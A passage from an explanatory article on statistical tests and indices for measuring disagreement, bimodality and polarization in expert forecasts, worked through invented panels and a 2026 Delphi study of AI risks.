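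*critband* (2026), a guide to a Python package for such tests, writes the dip as inf sup |Fₙ(x) − F(x)|, with the supremum taken over all values x and the infimum over all unimodal distributions F. The null hypothesis is that the population has one peak. A small p-value is evidence against this but doesn't show how many peaks there are, and a large p-value may only mean that the sample was too small.

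The dip is 0.05 for Panel A, 0.25 for Panel B and 0.10 for Panel C. The smallest possible dip for ten answers is 0.05, and the largest possible for a sample of any size is 0.25. Panel B's dip is high enough to reject a single peak even with so few experts, but Panel C's is not. The dip therefore distinguishes an even split from a small minority, unlike the bimodality coefficient.

These values come from identical answers, which are common in rounded data. When several people give the same answer, the cumulative curve jumps at that point. The curve of a single-peaked distribution can jump only at its peak. If a share w of the answers falls on one number away from the peak, a smooth curve can at best pass through the middle of the jump, leaving a gap of w/2. The dip is therefore at least half the share of the second most popular answer. In all three panels it is exactly half, with shares of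 10, 50 and 20 percent giving dips of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.10. The distance between the groups does not matter, so Panel B would have the same dip if its two camps had answered 49 and 51.

### Silverman's bandwidth test

Silverman's test, from 1981, uses the amount of smoothing needed to remove the extra peaks. The analyst replaces each answer with a small normal curve centred on it and averages the curves. The standard deviation of the small curves is called the bandwidth, h, and the smoothed density is

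f(x) = [K((x − x₁)/h) + … + K((x − xₙ)/h)] / (nh),

where K is the standard normal density.

With a tiny bandwidth, every distinct answer has its own peak. As the bandwidth grows, the peaks merge, and with normal curves the number of peaks never increases. The critical bandwidth is the smallest one that leaves only one peak, and a large critical bandwidth suggests that the extra peaks are real.

The condition on two normal groups gives the critical bandwidths of Panels B and C directly. Panel B's two equal camps are 40 points apart, so their peaks merge when the bandwidth is half that distance, or 20 points. Panel C's camps split 80–20 and are 50 points apart, so their peaks merge at 50/2.98, or about 16.8 points. For Panel A, a numerical calculation gives about 9.4 points. These figures are comparable because all three panels have the same standard deviation, and Panel B needs the most smoothing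 to merge into one peak.

To judge whether a critical bandwidth is unusually large, the analyst draws many new samples from the curve smoothed just enough to have one peak. Smoothing widens this curve slightly, so the analyst shrinks the samples to restore the original variance. The p-value is the share of samples that need at least as much smoothing as the real data to show one peak. The same procedure can test for two peaks against three or more.

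Counting peaks after choosing a bandwidth by eye is much less reliable. *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass* (Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal, 2016) uses the example of the paper thickness of 485 Mexican stamps from 1872. Smoothing the thickness measurements with one bandwidth gives four peaks, and roughly halving the bandwidth gives seven.

Silverman's test is sensitive to outliers. A lone answer far from the rest forms its own small peak, which disappears only under heavy smoothing. Hall and York showed that on a scale without limits, the most extreme answers generally determine the critical bandwidth. Their version of the test counts peaks only inside a chosen interval. This is more convenient for probabilities than for log odds, which have no limits.

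### Distance from unimodality for binned answers

Both tests were designed for measurements on a continuous scale. A simpler measure, called normalized distance from unimodality, is available for rating scales and binned percentages. In a bar chart with a single peak, the bars never rise as you move outwards from the tallest one in either direction. The measure is the largest such rise from one bar to the next, divided by the height of the tallest bar, so it is 0 for a single-peaked chart.

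With bins 20 points wide, Panel A has 1, 1, 6, 1 and 1 answers in its five bins. The bars never rise on the way out from the centre, so it scores 0. Panel B has 0, 5, 0, 5 and 0 answers, and the rise from 0 to 5 gives it a score of 5/5 = 1. Panel C has eight answers in its tallest bar and a rise from 0 to 2 at the low end, so it scores 2/8 = 0.25. This ranking is sensible, and Panel C's score also reflects the size of the minority.

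Unfortunately it depends on the bins.

| Bin width | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.17 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 20 points | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 25 points | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Widening the bins from 20 to 25 points lowers Panel B's score from the highest possible to the lowest, because the two camps then fall into neighbouring bins. The measure also uses only the largest rise from one bar to the next. Bars of 10, 2, 4, 6 and 8 score 0.2, while bars of 10, 2, 2, 2 and 8 score 0.6, although the second peak is equally tall in both.

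Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, applied the measure to ratings of toxicity or hate speech in online comments and chatbot dialogues. They warn that estimates from a few raters are very noisy, and they call the measure undefined for two raters and barely useful for three. For example, three people who choose 1, 3 and 5 on a five-step scale get the maximum score of 1, just like a large population with three separate camps.

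### Error rates in simulations

A test can fail by finding a second peak where there is none (a false alarm) or by missing one that exists. A test at the 5 percent level should give false alarms in at most 5 percent of samples from single-peaked populations. If it gives far fewer, it is stricter than necessary and will usually miss more real peaks.

Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues drew 500 samples of each size from 25 known distributions, ten of which have one peak. The table gives the false positives at the 5 percent level for one of those ten.

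| Test | 50 answers | 200 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dip | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Silverman | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hall and York | 2.2% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Cheng and Hall | 7.2% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues | 6.4% | 4.4% | 5.2% |

The dip test and Silverman's original test are both far too cautious. With 1,000 answers, the dip test gave false alarms in under 0.2 percent of samples from all ten distributions, even at the 10 percent level. The dip test is so cautious because it compares the data with an even spread, which tends to produce larger dips than bell-shaped distributions do. Cheng and Hall's version instead compares the data with a distribution whose peak is about as sharp as the one in the data. It uses a statistic called excess mass, which for a single peak is twice the dip, according to *Multimode* (2018), a guide to software for these tests.

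The newest test in the table also uses excess mass, but it draws its comparison samples from a smoothed version of the data. It had the most accurate false-alarm rates overall, though its inventors ran the comparison. None of the last three tests in the table was best at finding real second peaks in every case. Cheng and Hall's did best on several distributions with only 50 answers, while Hall and York's was the only one to detect a small second peak in another distribution, the case most like a field with a few dissenters.

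The dip test is also conservative on real data. *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions* applied it to the activity of 22,283 genes, using a cut-off of 0.037, the 5 percent significance level for samples of 200. Only eight genes exceeded it. If every gene had a single peak and the false-alarm rate were 5 percent, about 1,100 would have exceeded it by chance. Another index classed 1,596 of the same genes as two-peaked, so the choice of method can change the count about 200-fold.

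Pfister and colleagues report that an earlier comparison by two of them mostly favoured the dip test over the bimodality coefficient. They suggest using both and trusting a finding of two peaks mainly when the two measures agree. *Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS (2018)* reports that Silverman's test has more power than the dip test in moderate to large samples, but can be too conservative without adjustment.

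Newer methods have trouble with small groups too. Kreider (2026), in *Evaluating Spacing Tests of Multi-Modality*, sorts the answers by size and looks for places where the gaps between neighbouring answers widen. In simulations, results for a small group next to a larger one varied from sample to sample. The approach also seems a poor fit for rounded percentages, where most gaps are zero or a whole multiple of the rounding unit.

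### Small panels

All of these simulations used at least 50 answers, but many expert panels are smaller, including the 29 AI experts in the extinction tournament. With so few answers, failing to reject a single peak is little evidence that the experts form one group.

No test can fully solve the problem, because a small panel may not include the minority at all. If 10 percent of a field holds a dissenting view, a random panel of ten has no dissenters 35 percent of the time and exactly one 39 percent of the time. Almost three-quarters of such panels therefore have at most one dissenter, and a single dissenting answer looks the same as an individual eccentricity.

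The problem is milder in larger surveys. A minority can add at most half its share of respondents to the dip. In a survey of 200 people, a camp of ten adds no more than 0.025, however far its answers are from everyone else's, and the cut-off is 0.037. An analyst looking for a small camp would do better to report its size and the empty range around it than to rely on the dip test.

### Round numbers

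Heaping, the crowding of answers on round numbers such as 10 and 50 percent, has the opposite effect and can make the dip test reject a single peak almost every time. The dip is at least half the share of the second most popular answer, so in a survey of 200 it exceeds the cut-off of 0.037 whenever at least 15 people give each of two round numbers, regardless of the underlying opinions. If opinions were spread perfectly evenly from 0 to 100 percent and everyone rounded to the nearest ten, about 20 people would give each answer from 10 to 90. The dip would be about 0.05, and the analyst would wrongly report several peaks.

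Larger samples make this problem worse because the cut-off for significance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, while each heap's share of the answers stays the same. With 800 respondents, two heaps of 4 percent are enough to produce a significant result. The very low false-alarm rates in the simulations therefore apply only to unrounded data, and a significant dip test on raw survey percentages is evidence of little more than rounding.

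Rounding affects the other methods to different degrees. Rounding to the nearest ten changes the bimodality coefficient of the even spread only from 0.56 to 0.54. Silverman's test works fairly well with evenly spaced heaps, because two equal heaps ten points apart merge at a bandwidth of five points, but it is still unreliable when some round numbers are much more popular than others. Distance from unimodality is badly distorted if the bins are narrower than the rounding. In bins of five points, the evenly spread answers fill every second bin, and the score is close to 1. Requiring the dip test and the bimodality coefficient to agree does not solve the problem when the answers are both heaped and skewed, as they are in the AI surveys, because heaping can distort the dip test while skew distorts the bimodality coefficient.

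One remedy is jittering, adding a small random number to each answer to undo the rounding. If people rounded to the nearest ten, the analyst replaces each 30 with a random number between 25 and 35. In the example above, this restores the even spread almost perfectly, and the dip test works as intended. But real respondents round some answers more coarsely than others. An answer of 50 percent may stand for anything from 35 to 65, while an answer of 1 percent probably doesn't stand for 6. Too little jitter leaves the heaps in place, and too much can fill a real gap between two camps. Each random draw also gives a slightly different p-value, so the analyst should repeat the jittering many times and report the range.

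Another remedy is to include the rounding in the comparison. The analyst draws samples from a single-peaked distribution, rounds the simulated answers as the respondents seem to have done, and calculates the dip of each rounded sample. The observed dip then has to exceed what rounding alone would produce. This is better than jittering in principle, but it requires a believable account of how people round.

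A test built for discrete data avoids the dip's problem with ties by using only the number of answers in each bin. The analyst finds the single-peaked set of bar heights that makes the observed counts most probable, then calculates how often it would produce counts that depart at least as far from a single peak. For Panel B, with counts of 0, 5, 0, 5 and 0, the best single-peaked explanation puts 25 percent of the field in the second bin, 25 percent in the third and 50 percent in the fourth. The probability of getting exactly these counts is then

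252 × 0.25⁵ × 0.5⁵ = 0.008,

where 252 is the number of ways to divide ten people into two groups of five. No other result that this distribution can produce departs as far, measured by the likelihood ratio, so the p-value is 0.008. For Panel C, if the answers of 60 count towards the middle bin, the best single-peaked explanation has 10, 10 and 80 percent in the first three bins, and the p-value is 0.11. A panel of ten can therefore give good evidence of an even split with an empty centre, but two dissenters out of ten are compatible with a single peak.

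The bins still have to be wide enough to absorb the rounding, but no fixed width does this when people round finely near zero and coarsely near 50. An analyst can repeat the test with several sets of bins and report whether the second peak appears in all of them.

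## Indices of agreement, entropy and polarization

A test for several peaks assesses one set of answers at a time, and its p-value depends heavily on the number of respondents. It can't show whether experts are more divided about pandemics than about nuclear war, or whether a field has become more divided since the last survey. For these comparisons, researchers use an index, a formula that turns the whole distribution of answers into a single number. Most indices have one fixed score for complete agreement and another for the greatest possible division, which usually means an even split between the two ends of the scale.

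Two very different distributions can have the same score on any index, so choosing an index means deciding which differences matter. Some indices depend only on group sizes, some also on the distance between answers, and some give extra weight to large groups. The three invented panels have equal variance, but these indices rank them in several orders.

### Entropy

Entropy measures how evenly answers are divided among categories. If a share p₁ of the experts chooses the first category, p₂ the second and so on, the entropy in bits is

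H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ),

where empty categories count as zero. It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and reaches its maximum, log₂ k, when the answers are spread evenly over all k categories. One bit is the entropy of an even split between two answers.

Panel B has that split, so its entropy is 1 bit. Panel C, with shares of 20 and 80 percent, has 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.72 bits. In Panel A, four experts each give a different answer and the other six share one, which gives 4 × 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 1.77 bits. Entropy therefore ranks Panel A as the most divided, although it has the largest central group and Panel B has nobody in the centre.

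The ranking looks odd because entropy ignores the distance between answers. Panel B would still have an entropy of 1 bit if its camps had answered 49 and 51 percent, or 0 and 100. Entropy also depends heavily on the width of the categories. Ten experts who answer 41, 42 and so on up to 50 percent have an entropy of 3.32 bits, the highest possible for ten people, if each category is one point wide, and zero if a single category covers 41 to 50.

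Entropy is a much better choice when the categories have no order. If experts pick the most serious risk from a list, there is no meaningful distance between "cyberattacks" and "unemployment", so the main thing to measure is how evenly their choices are spread across the list. Entropy discards too much information when experts give probabilities, because it ignores how far apart their estimates are.

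Other tools from information theory do take account of how different two probabilities are. Adams and colleagues, whose simulated people hold opinions in the form of probability distributions, propose two such measures, each averaged over all pairs of people. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite when one expert answers zero and the other doesn't. The other is the Hellinger distance, which stays finite. For a yes-or-no event with stated probabilities p and q, the squared distance is

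H² = 1 − √(pq) − √((1 − p)(1 − q)).

This distance is 0.007 between 50 and 51 percent, 0.030 between 1 and 2 percent, and 0.071 between 0 and 1 percent. It stretches differences near zero, though less than log odds do, and it stays finite when an answer is exactly zero. That makes it a reasonable compromise for small probabilities when several respondents answer zero, although few readers will find its units intuitive.

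### Agreement on ordered scales

Indices of ordinal agreement are for rating scales, where the steps between options may not be equal. Cees van der Eijk's agreement coefficient, A, ranges from −1 to 1. It is −1 when answers are split evenly between the two end options, 0 when they are spread evenly over all the options, and 1 when everyone chooses the same option.

1. Cut the bar chart into horizontal layers, so that within each layer every occupied option has the same height.
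2. Score each layer as U × [1 − (S − 1)/(K − 1)], where K is the number of options on the scale and S is the number occupied in that layer. The second factor penalizes layers that cover many options, and U penalizes gaps.
3. Average the scores, weighting each layer by the number of people in it.

To find U, take every set of three options in order and mark each option as occupied or empty. Let T be the number of sets in which two occupied options come before or after an empty one, which fits a single peak. Let G be the number with an empty option between two occupied ones, which does not. Then

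U = [(K − 2)T − (K − 1)G] / [(K − 2)(T + G)],

and U is 1 if there are no sets of either kind.

On a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, K is 11. Panel B forms a single layer with T = 6 and G = 3, so U is (54 − 30)/81 = 0.30 and the score is 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27. Panel C has two layers. The bottom layer contains both dissenters and two members of the majority, and it scores 0.06. The other six people form a layer that scores 1. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.06 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.62. Panel A scores 0.59, slightly below C.

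A difference that small depends on how the answers are binned. With five bins of 20 points, Panel A scores 0.50. Panel C scores 0.67 if answers of exactly 60 percent go into the middle bin, but 0.43 if they go into the next one up. Van der Eijk's coefficient is best kept for ratings with a fixed set of options, where the analyst doesn't have to choose boundaries.

William Tastle and Mark Wierman's consensus index combines the logarithm from entropy with the distance of each answer from the mean:

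consensus = 1 + Σ pᵢ log₂(1 − |xᵢ − m| / d),

where m is the mean and d the length of the scale. It is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the experts split evenly between the two ends. In Panel B everyone is 20 points from the mean, so the index is 1 + log₂ 0.8 = 0.68. Panel C scores 0.73 and Panel A 0.79. The length d has to be that of the whole scale, here 100 points. An analyst who used the observed range of 40 points for Panel B would get a consensus of zero, as if the two camps had answered 0 and 100 percent.

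Tastle and Wierman meant the index for ordered categories, but it subtracts a mean from the category numbers and so treats the steps between categories as equal. In practice it behaves much like the variance. Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, listed every way in which 100 people can answer on a five-point scale, about 2.3 million distributions once mirror images count as one, and compared how different indices rank them. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The tau between Tastle and Wierman's index and the variance was 0.92, so the index adds little for someone who already reports the standard deviation.

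### The Esteban–Ray index

The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray wanted to measure how sharply a society divides into groups that might come into conflict. Their index from 1994 assumes that antagonism grows with the distance between two people's positions, which they call alienation, and with the number of people who share one's own position, which they call identification. Without its scaling constant, the index is

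ER = Σₓ Σᵧ π(x)^(1 + α) × π(y) × |x − y|,

where π(x) is the share of people at position x and the sums run over all pairs of positions.

If α is 0, the formula gives the average gap between two randomly chosen answers, which is 20 points for Panels A and B and 16 for Panel C. Panels A and B therefore score the same, as they do on variance. If α is 1, each person's gaps are also weighted by the share of the panel in that person's group. Panel C's majority then contributes 0.8² × 0.2 × 50 = 6.4 and its dissenters contribute 0.2² × 0.8 × 50 = 1.6, for a total of 8. Panel B scores highest, at 10, while Panel A scores only 5.6 because each of its four outliers is in a group of one, so their gaps get little weight. The highest possible score when α is 1 is 25, for an even split between 0 and 100 percent.

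α sets how much group size matters. Esteban and Ray's axioms allow values up to about 1.6. With an α of 2, Panel C would overtake Panel B, by 5.4 to 5, because Panel C's group of eight would get so much weight.

The weight on group size is a serious problem for percentages, because the formula treats every distinct value as a separate group. Suppose the five experts at 30 percent in Panel B had answered 29, 29.5, 30, 30.5 and 31, and the five at 70 had been spread in the same way. No answer has moved by more than one point, but with an α of 1 the score falls from 10 to about 2. Aranda and colleagues give a milder example with an α of 0.8, in which a quarter of the people are at each end of the scale and half are in the middle. When two-fifths of the middle group move outwards by a tenth of the scale, half of them in each direction, the score falls from about 0.53 to 0.44, although people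 are now further apart.

Heaping makes this worse because respondents who round to the nearest ten form large groups and produce a high score, while respondents who are just as divided but answer precisely produce a low one. An analyst should bin the answers before calculating the index, and then check whether different bins change the result. A later version of the index by Duclos, Esteban and Ray avoids bins by using a smoothed density, but the analyst must then choose how much to smooth.

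### Axioms for polarization

Before choosing a formula for an index, economists often set axioms that specify which direction the index should move when a distribution changes in a simple way. Esteban and Ray used three such axioms.

- Start with one large group and two small groups that are far from it and close to each other. Merging the small groups at the point halfway between them should raise polarization.
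- Start with a large group at one end, a smaller one at the other end, and a third group between them that is already closer to the smaller one. Moving the third group further from the large one should raise polarization.
- Start with equal groups at the two ends and another group exactly in the middle. Moving equal numbers of people from the middle to each end should raise polarization.

The variance satisfies the second and third axioms. It fails the first, for example, when a panel has six experts at 20 percent, two at 70 and two at 80, and the last four all move to 75.

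| Measure | Before the merger | After |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 736 | 726 |
| Esteban–Ray, α = 0 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| Esteban–Ray, α = 1 | 10.7 | 13.2 |

The four experts now agree with each other, so the total spread falls slightly. But most people would call the field more polarized than before, because the majority now faces a single minority of four instead of two pairs. The variance reflects only the smaller spread. The Esteban–Ray index with an α of 1 gives more weight to the larger group that has formed.

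This failure counts against the variance only as a measure of polarization. Someone who wants to know how far apart experts' answers are, regardless of whether they form camps, may well prefer a measure that falls when four people come to agree. The axioms describe what Esteban and Ray meant by polarization, so someone with a different purpose need not accept them.

Lee and Sobel's five axioms come from related research on the shrinking middle class, which looks for movement away from a central point towards two poles. Three of the axioms require that the index depend only on the distribution and not on the sample size, that it adjust in a simple way when someone relabels the scale, and that it measure a true mathematical distance from a fully polarized distribution. The other two require that the index not fall when answers move away from the centre towards the poles, or when answers on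 the same side of the centre move closer together while their mean stays fixed. The variance fails the last requirement for the reason given earlier. The bimodality coefficient fails the axiom about sample size and the one about moving answers towards the poles.

Their own index uses the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. In the version they apply to surveys, the lower half of the answers moves to the bottom of the scale and the upper half to the top. On a scale from 0 to 1, the index is

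I = 1 − 2^(1/p) × W,

where W is the average distance moved if p is 1, and the square root of the average squared distance if p is 2. A field that is already split evenly between the two ends needs no movement and scores 1.

With p at 1, the answers in Panel B move 0.3 on average, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.40. Panel A scores 0.24 and Panel C 0.20. Aranda and colleagues prove a result that explains these figures. It implies that this version of the index is twice the average distance from the median. This version satisfies Lee and Sobel's clustering axiom only in the weak sense that the score doesn't fall. In the merger example, the score stays at 0.44 even though a larger camp forms.

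With p at 2, the merger raises the score, but only from 0.531 to 0.533. This version also gives a score of 0.29 when all ten experts answer 50 percent, but zero when they all answer 0 or all answer 100 percent. Lee and Sobel defend this by arguing that extreme opinions are more stable than moderate ones, so agreement in the middle is more fragile. That may be true of the public's views on vaccination, but the nonzero score seems a poor feature for expert probabilities, because a panel that agrees completely on 50 percent has no disagreement to measure.

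Lee and Sobel also calculate confidence intervals, which most users of such indices leave out. They applied their index to a survey in which people in 11 countries rated, from 0 to 100, whether governments should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. The United States and the United Kingdom had the highest index scores, and China, France and India the lowest. The survey's researchers had sorted most of the countries into three groups by looking at the charts. Of the three countries in the middle group, only Australia scored significantly below the top two with p set to 1. If surveys of 1,000 or more people per country can't separate these cases, small differences between panels of a few dozen experts mean very little. In Panel C, the Esteban–Ray index with an α of 1 would fall from 8 to 4.5 if one of the two dissenters joined the majority.

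Aranda and colleagues define polarization as resistance to consensus. Their index, minimal effort to consensus or MEC, is the smallest total effort that would bring everyone to a single position y:

MEC = minimum over y of Σ π(x)^α × |x − y|^β.

The exponent α again gives extra weight to large groups, and β sets how quickly the effort rises with distance. If both are 1, MEC is the average distance from the median. If α is 1 and β is 2, it is the variance. MEC satisfies all three of Esteban and Ray's axioms whenever α is greater than 1. With the preferred settings of α = 2 and β = 1.15, the merger in the example raises the score from 18 to 36 percent of its maximum.

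Unlike the other indices, this calculation also gives the position y at which agreement would take the least effort. For Panel C, y is almost exactly 60 percent, so the two dissenters would do nearly all the moving. Aranda and colleagues prove that with two groups, the smaller always bears more of the total effort.

MEC can also fall when some people become more extreme. In one of their examples, 40 people stand at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 60 stand at 0.75. With both exponents at 2, moving between 1 and 17 of the 60 to 1 lowers the score, because the large group's loss of members outweighs the greater distance. Moving more than 17 raises it. This makes some sense for political blocs, which lose strength when they splinter, but it is awkward in a measure of how much experts disagree. Like the Esteban–Ray index, MEC is also sensitive to tiny differences. In the version of Panel B with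 answers between 29 and 31 and between 69 and 71, it falls to about a fifth of its original value.

The table gives the three panels' scores. The first two indices listed below entropy measure agreement, so the panel with the lowest score on each is the most divided.

| Index | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C | Most divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, in bits | 1.77 | 1 | 0.72 | A |
| Van der Eijk's agreement, 11 options | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.62 | B |
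| Tastle and Wierman's consensus | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.73 | B |
| Esteban–Ray, α = 0 | 20 | 20 | 16 | A and B |
| Esteban–Ray, α = 1 | 5.6 | 10 | 8 | B |
| Lee and Sobel's index, p = 1 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.20 | B |
| Lee and Sobel's index, p = 2 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 | B |
| MEC (2, 1.15), percent of maximum | 4 | 35 | 8 | B |

Almost every index that uses distance ranks Panel B, with its two equal camps, as the most divided. The indices differ on whether a majority with two united dissenters is more divided than a large centre with scattered outliers, and no calculation can settle that. Any report of one of these numbers for a field like Panel A or C should include the distribution too.

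### Testing the indices against expert judgment

Axioms help people choose an index only if they accept the axioms, so Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima instead asked 60 researchers who study polarization to each score 15 invented histograms from 0 (not polarized) to 100 (maximally polarized). Aranda and colleagues later compared the resulting ranking of the histograms with the ranking that each index produces.

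| Index | Kendall's tau with the researchers' ranking |
|---|---|
| Esteban–Ray, α = 0.8 | 0.89 |
| MEC (2, 1.15) | 0.89 |
| MEC (1, 1), the average distance from the median | 0.77 |
| Van der Eijk's index | 0.67 |
| Esteban–Ray, α = 1.6 | 0.52 |

Fifteen histograms make 105 pairs. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.89 means that an index orders about 99 of those pairs as the researchers did, and a tau of 0.77 means about 93. The simplest measure in the table, the average distance from the median, therefore does fairly well, matching the researchers on about six fewer pairs than the leading indices. The two versions of the Esteban–Ray index differ far more from each other than the better one differs from MEC, so the choice of α matters more here than the choice of formula.

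MEC's result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Aranda and colleagues searched for the values of α and β that best matched this ranking and then reported the match on the same 15 histograms. A fair test would need new histograms and new judges. The Esteban–Ray index also depends on a chosen setting, but only one.

Koudenburg and colleagues also built an index by fitting a formula to the researchers' scores. Aranda and colleagues point out that on a five-step scale it returns zero whenever the two lowest or the two highest steps are empty, however the answers are distributed among the other steps. It would therefore be poorly suited to forecasts of rare events. If half a panel gave a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and half gave 35 percent, all the answers would fall in the lowest two-fifths of the scale, and the index would show no polarization.

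An index that agrees with the 60 researchers matches how specialists use the word "polarized", but a high score may not predict outcomes such as a field failing to settle on advice or experts no longer citing each other.

### Consensus cut-offs in Delphi studies

Organisers of expert panels often want to know whether the experts agree enough to justify reporting a joint view. This question arises most often in Delphi studies, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and comments, and then answer again, usually for a total of two or three rounds. The organisers count an item as settled once the answers pass a cut-off for consensus.

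There is no standard cut-off for consensus. Diamond and colleagues reviewed 100 Delphi studies in 2014 and found that the most common definition was a minimum percentage of agreement, with a median threshold of 75 percent. Other studies require a small interquartile range, or stable answers from one round to the next. If 75 percent of the experts must give the same answer, Panel C would pass and Panel A would fail. Both panels have an interquartile range of zero, so both would pass any rule based on that measure.

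The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, which medical panels use to judge treatments, has a more elaborate rule. Panelists rate each treatment from 1, clearly inappropriate, to 9, clearly appropriate. The disagreement index divides the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings by an allowance that depends on where those ratings lie:

disagreement index = (P₇₀ − P₃₀) / (2.35 + 1.5 × |5 − c|),

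where c is the point halfway between the two percentiles. A value above 1 counts as disagreement. The allowance grows towards the ends of the scale because a panel whose ratings are all at one end gives the same practical advice, even if the ratings vary.

If a probability of 0 percent corresponds to a rating of 1 and 100 percent to a rating of 9, Panel B's camps are at 3.4 and 6.6. The index is 3.2/2.35 = 1.36, which counts as disagreement. Panels A and C both score zero, because the middle 40 percent of answers within each panel are identical. The allowance can hide disagreement when the answers are probabilities. If Panel B's camps had answered 0 and 40 percent, they would be just as far apart, but the index would be 3.2/5.95 = 0.54, which would not count as disagreement. Few people would say that experts agree about a catastrophe when half of them rule it out and half give it a 40 percent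 chance.

### The 2026 Delphi study of AI risks

One of the largest recent uses of a Delphi cut-off is in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), in which 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts named their own areas of expertise and rated only the risks within them, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 experts. On five-point scales, they rated how vulnerable different industries and groups, such as AI developers and users, are to each risk. They also rated how responsible each group is for dealing with it.

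According to their methods section, Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90 percent of the answers lay within one point of the median and more than 60 percent lay exactly on it. The supplement gives the second threshold as 50 percent, and the figure captions mention only the first condition.

The second condition is important, although it appears only in the small print. If Panel B's answers are sorted into five bins, five experts are in the second bin and five in the fourth. The median is 3, and every answer is within one point of it. The first condition alone would therefore count two separate camps with nobody between them as a perfect consensus. The second condition prevents this because nobody chose 3.

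The experts agreed far more often about extreme ratings than about moderate ones. They reached consensus on 81 percent of the combinations of group and risk with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14 percent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's summary, describes the same pattern for industries and attributes it to uncertainty about how AI adoption will affect the moderately vulnerable ones.

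Part of the pattern probably comes from the rule itself. The median on a five-point scale can be 5 only if more than half of the answers are 5, so a median of "extremely vulnerable" always satisfies the 50 percent version of the second condition and comes close to satisfying the 60 percent version. A median of 3 does not guarantee this, because it can come from people who chose 3 or from a balance of higher and lower ratings. The first condition has the opposite effect, because it accepts three of the five ratings around a median of 3 but only two around a median of 5. The ratings are public, so anyone could compare the items again using an index without a cut-off.

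To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The researchers averaged these distributions rather than applying a consensus rule. Assuming no additional efforts to reduce the risks, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts' expected levels of harm were close together, around the middle of the scale, but that the experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe.

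The published averages do not show most of that disagreement. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average probability of catastrophe is 21.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 16.9 to 26.4. This interval reflects the precision of the average, and it narrows as more people reply, even if they disagree just as much. Its width implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points if all 120 experts who claimed knowledge of that risk gave a rating, and a somewhat smaller one if fewer did. A standard deviation larger than the mean would point to many low answers and a long tail of high ones.

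The experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most, this time from the whole list. The most popular choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8 percent of them picked. If each expert had picked three risks at random, about 12.5 percent would have picked each risk, so even the most popular choice was only about twice as popular as chance would make it. Entropy works well for a list like this because the risks have no natural order.

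No index can show why the experts disagree. Saeri and colleagues think disagreement about vulnerability is mostly about facts, which better evidence could settle, while disagreement about responsibility is mostly about values. More data on AI incidents might therefore reduce the first and leave the second almost unchanged, even if both start with the same score.

### Why falling spread may not mean persuasion

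Delphi organisers often treat a smaller spread in the last round as a sign of success. They hope it means that the experts have learned from each other's arguments or cleared up a misunderstanding about the question. Saeri and colleagues mention both, and expect anonymity to reduce the pressure to conform. Anonymity prevents experts from deferring to a famous colleague, but they can still defer to the majority because they can see where it stands.

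In this study, experts saw histograms of the group's answers, along with other people's comments. Someone who then moves their rating towards the tallest bar may have found the comments convincing or may feel uncomfortable as an outlier. The new ratings look the same in both cases. Suppose every member of Panel B moves a quarter of the way towards the group's mean of 50 percent without learning anything about the subject. The answers become 35 and 65, the variance falls from 400 to 225, and Tastle and Wierman's consensus rises from 0.68 to 0.77. The panel is still split into two equal camps, so its entropy is still 1 bit.

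Experts can reasonably move towards each other's answers, because a well-informed colleague's opinion is evidence. But their answers are then no longer independent. If nine experts have adjusted their estimates to match each other, their agreement supports the result less than if they had reached it separately, and a reader who sees only the final round can't tell whether they adjusted.

The spread can also fall because experts drop out. If Panel C's two dissenters left after the first round, the variance would go from 400 to zero without anyone changing their mind. In the AI risk study, 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. Any comparison between two rounds should therefore include only those who answered in both, and the organisers should check whether the people who left had unusual views.

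A survey's design can also hide real changes of mind. Saeri and colleagues saved time in the later rounds by filling in each expert's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave those answers unchanged. Stable answers may therefore reflect firm beliefs or a wish to finish the survey.

Organisers could test whether arguments or numbers make the answers converge by showing a random half of the panel only the comments and the other half only the histograms. If the answers converge just as much without the comments, conformity or simple averaging is the more likely explanation. Organisers could also ask everyone who changes an answer which argument persuaded them, and repeat the question some months later, when the memory of the group's answer has faded.

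Most studies do none of this, so the first round is usually the best measure of how much experts disagree. At that point nobody has seen anyone else's answer, though the first round may overstate the disagreement if some people misunderstood the question. If a study publishes the full distribution of answers for every round, readers can see how much of the final agreement was there from the start.

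## Finding groups of experts who think alike

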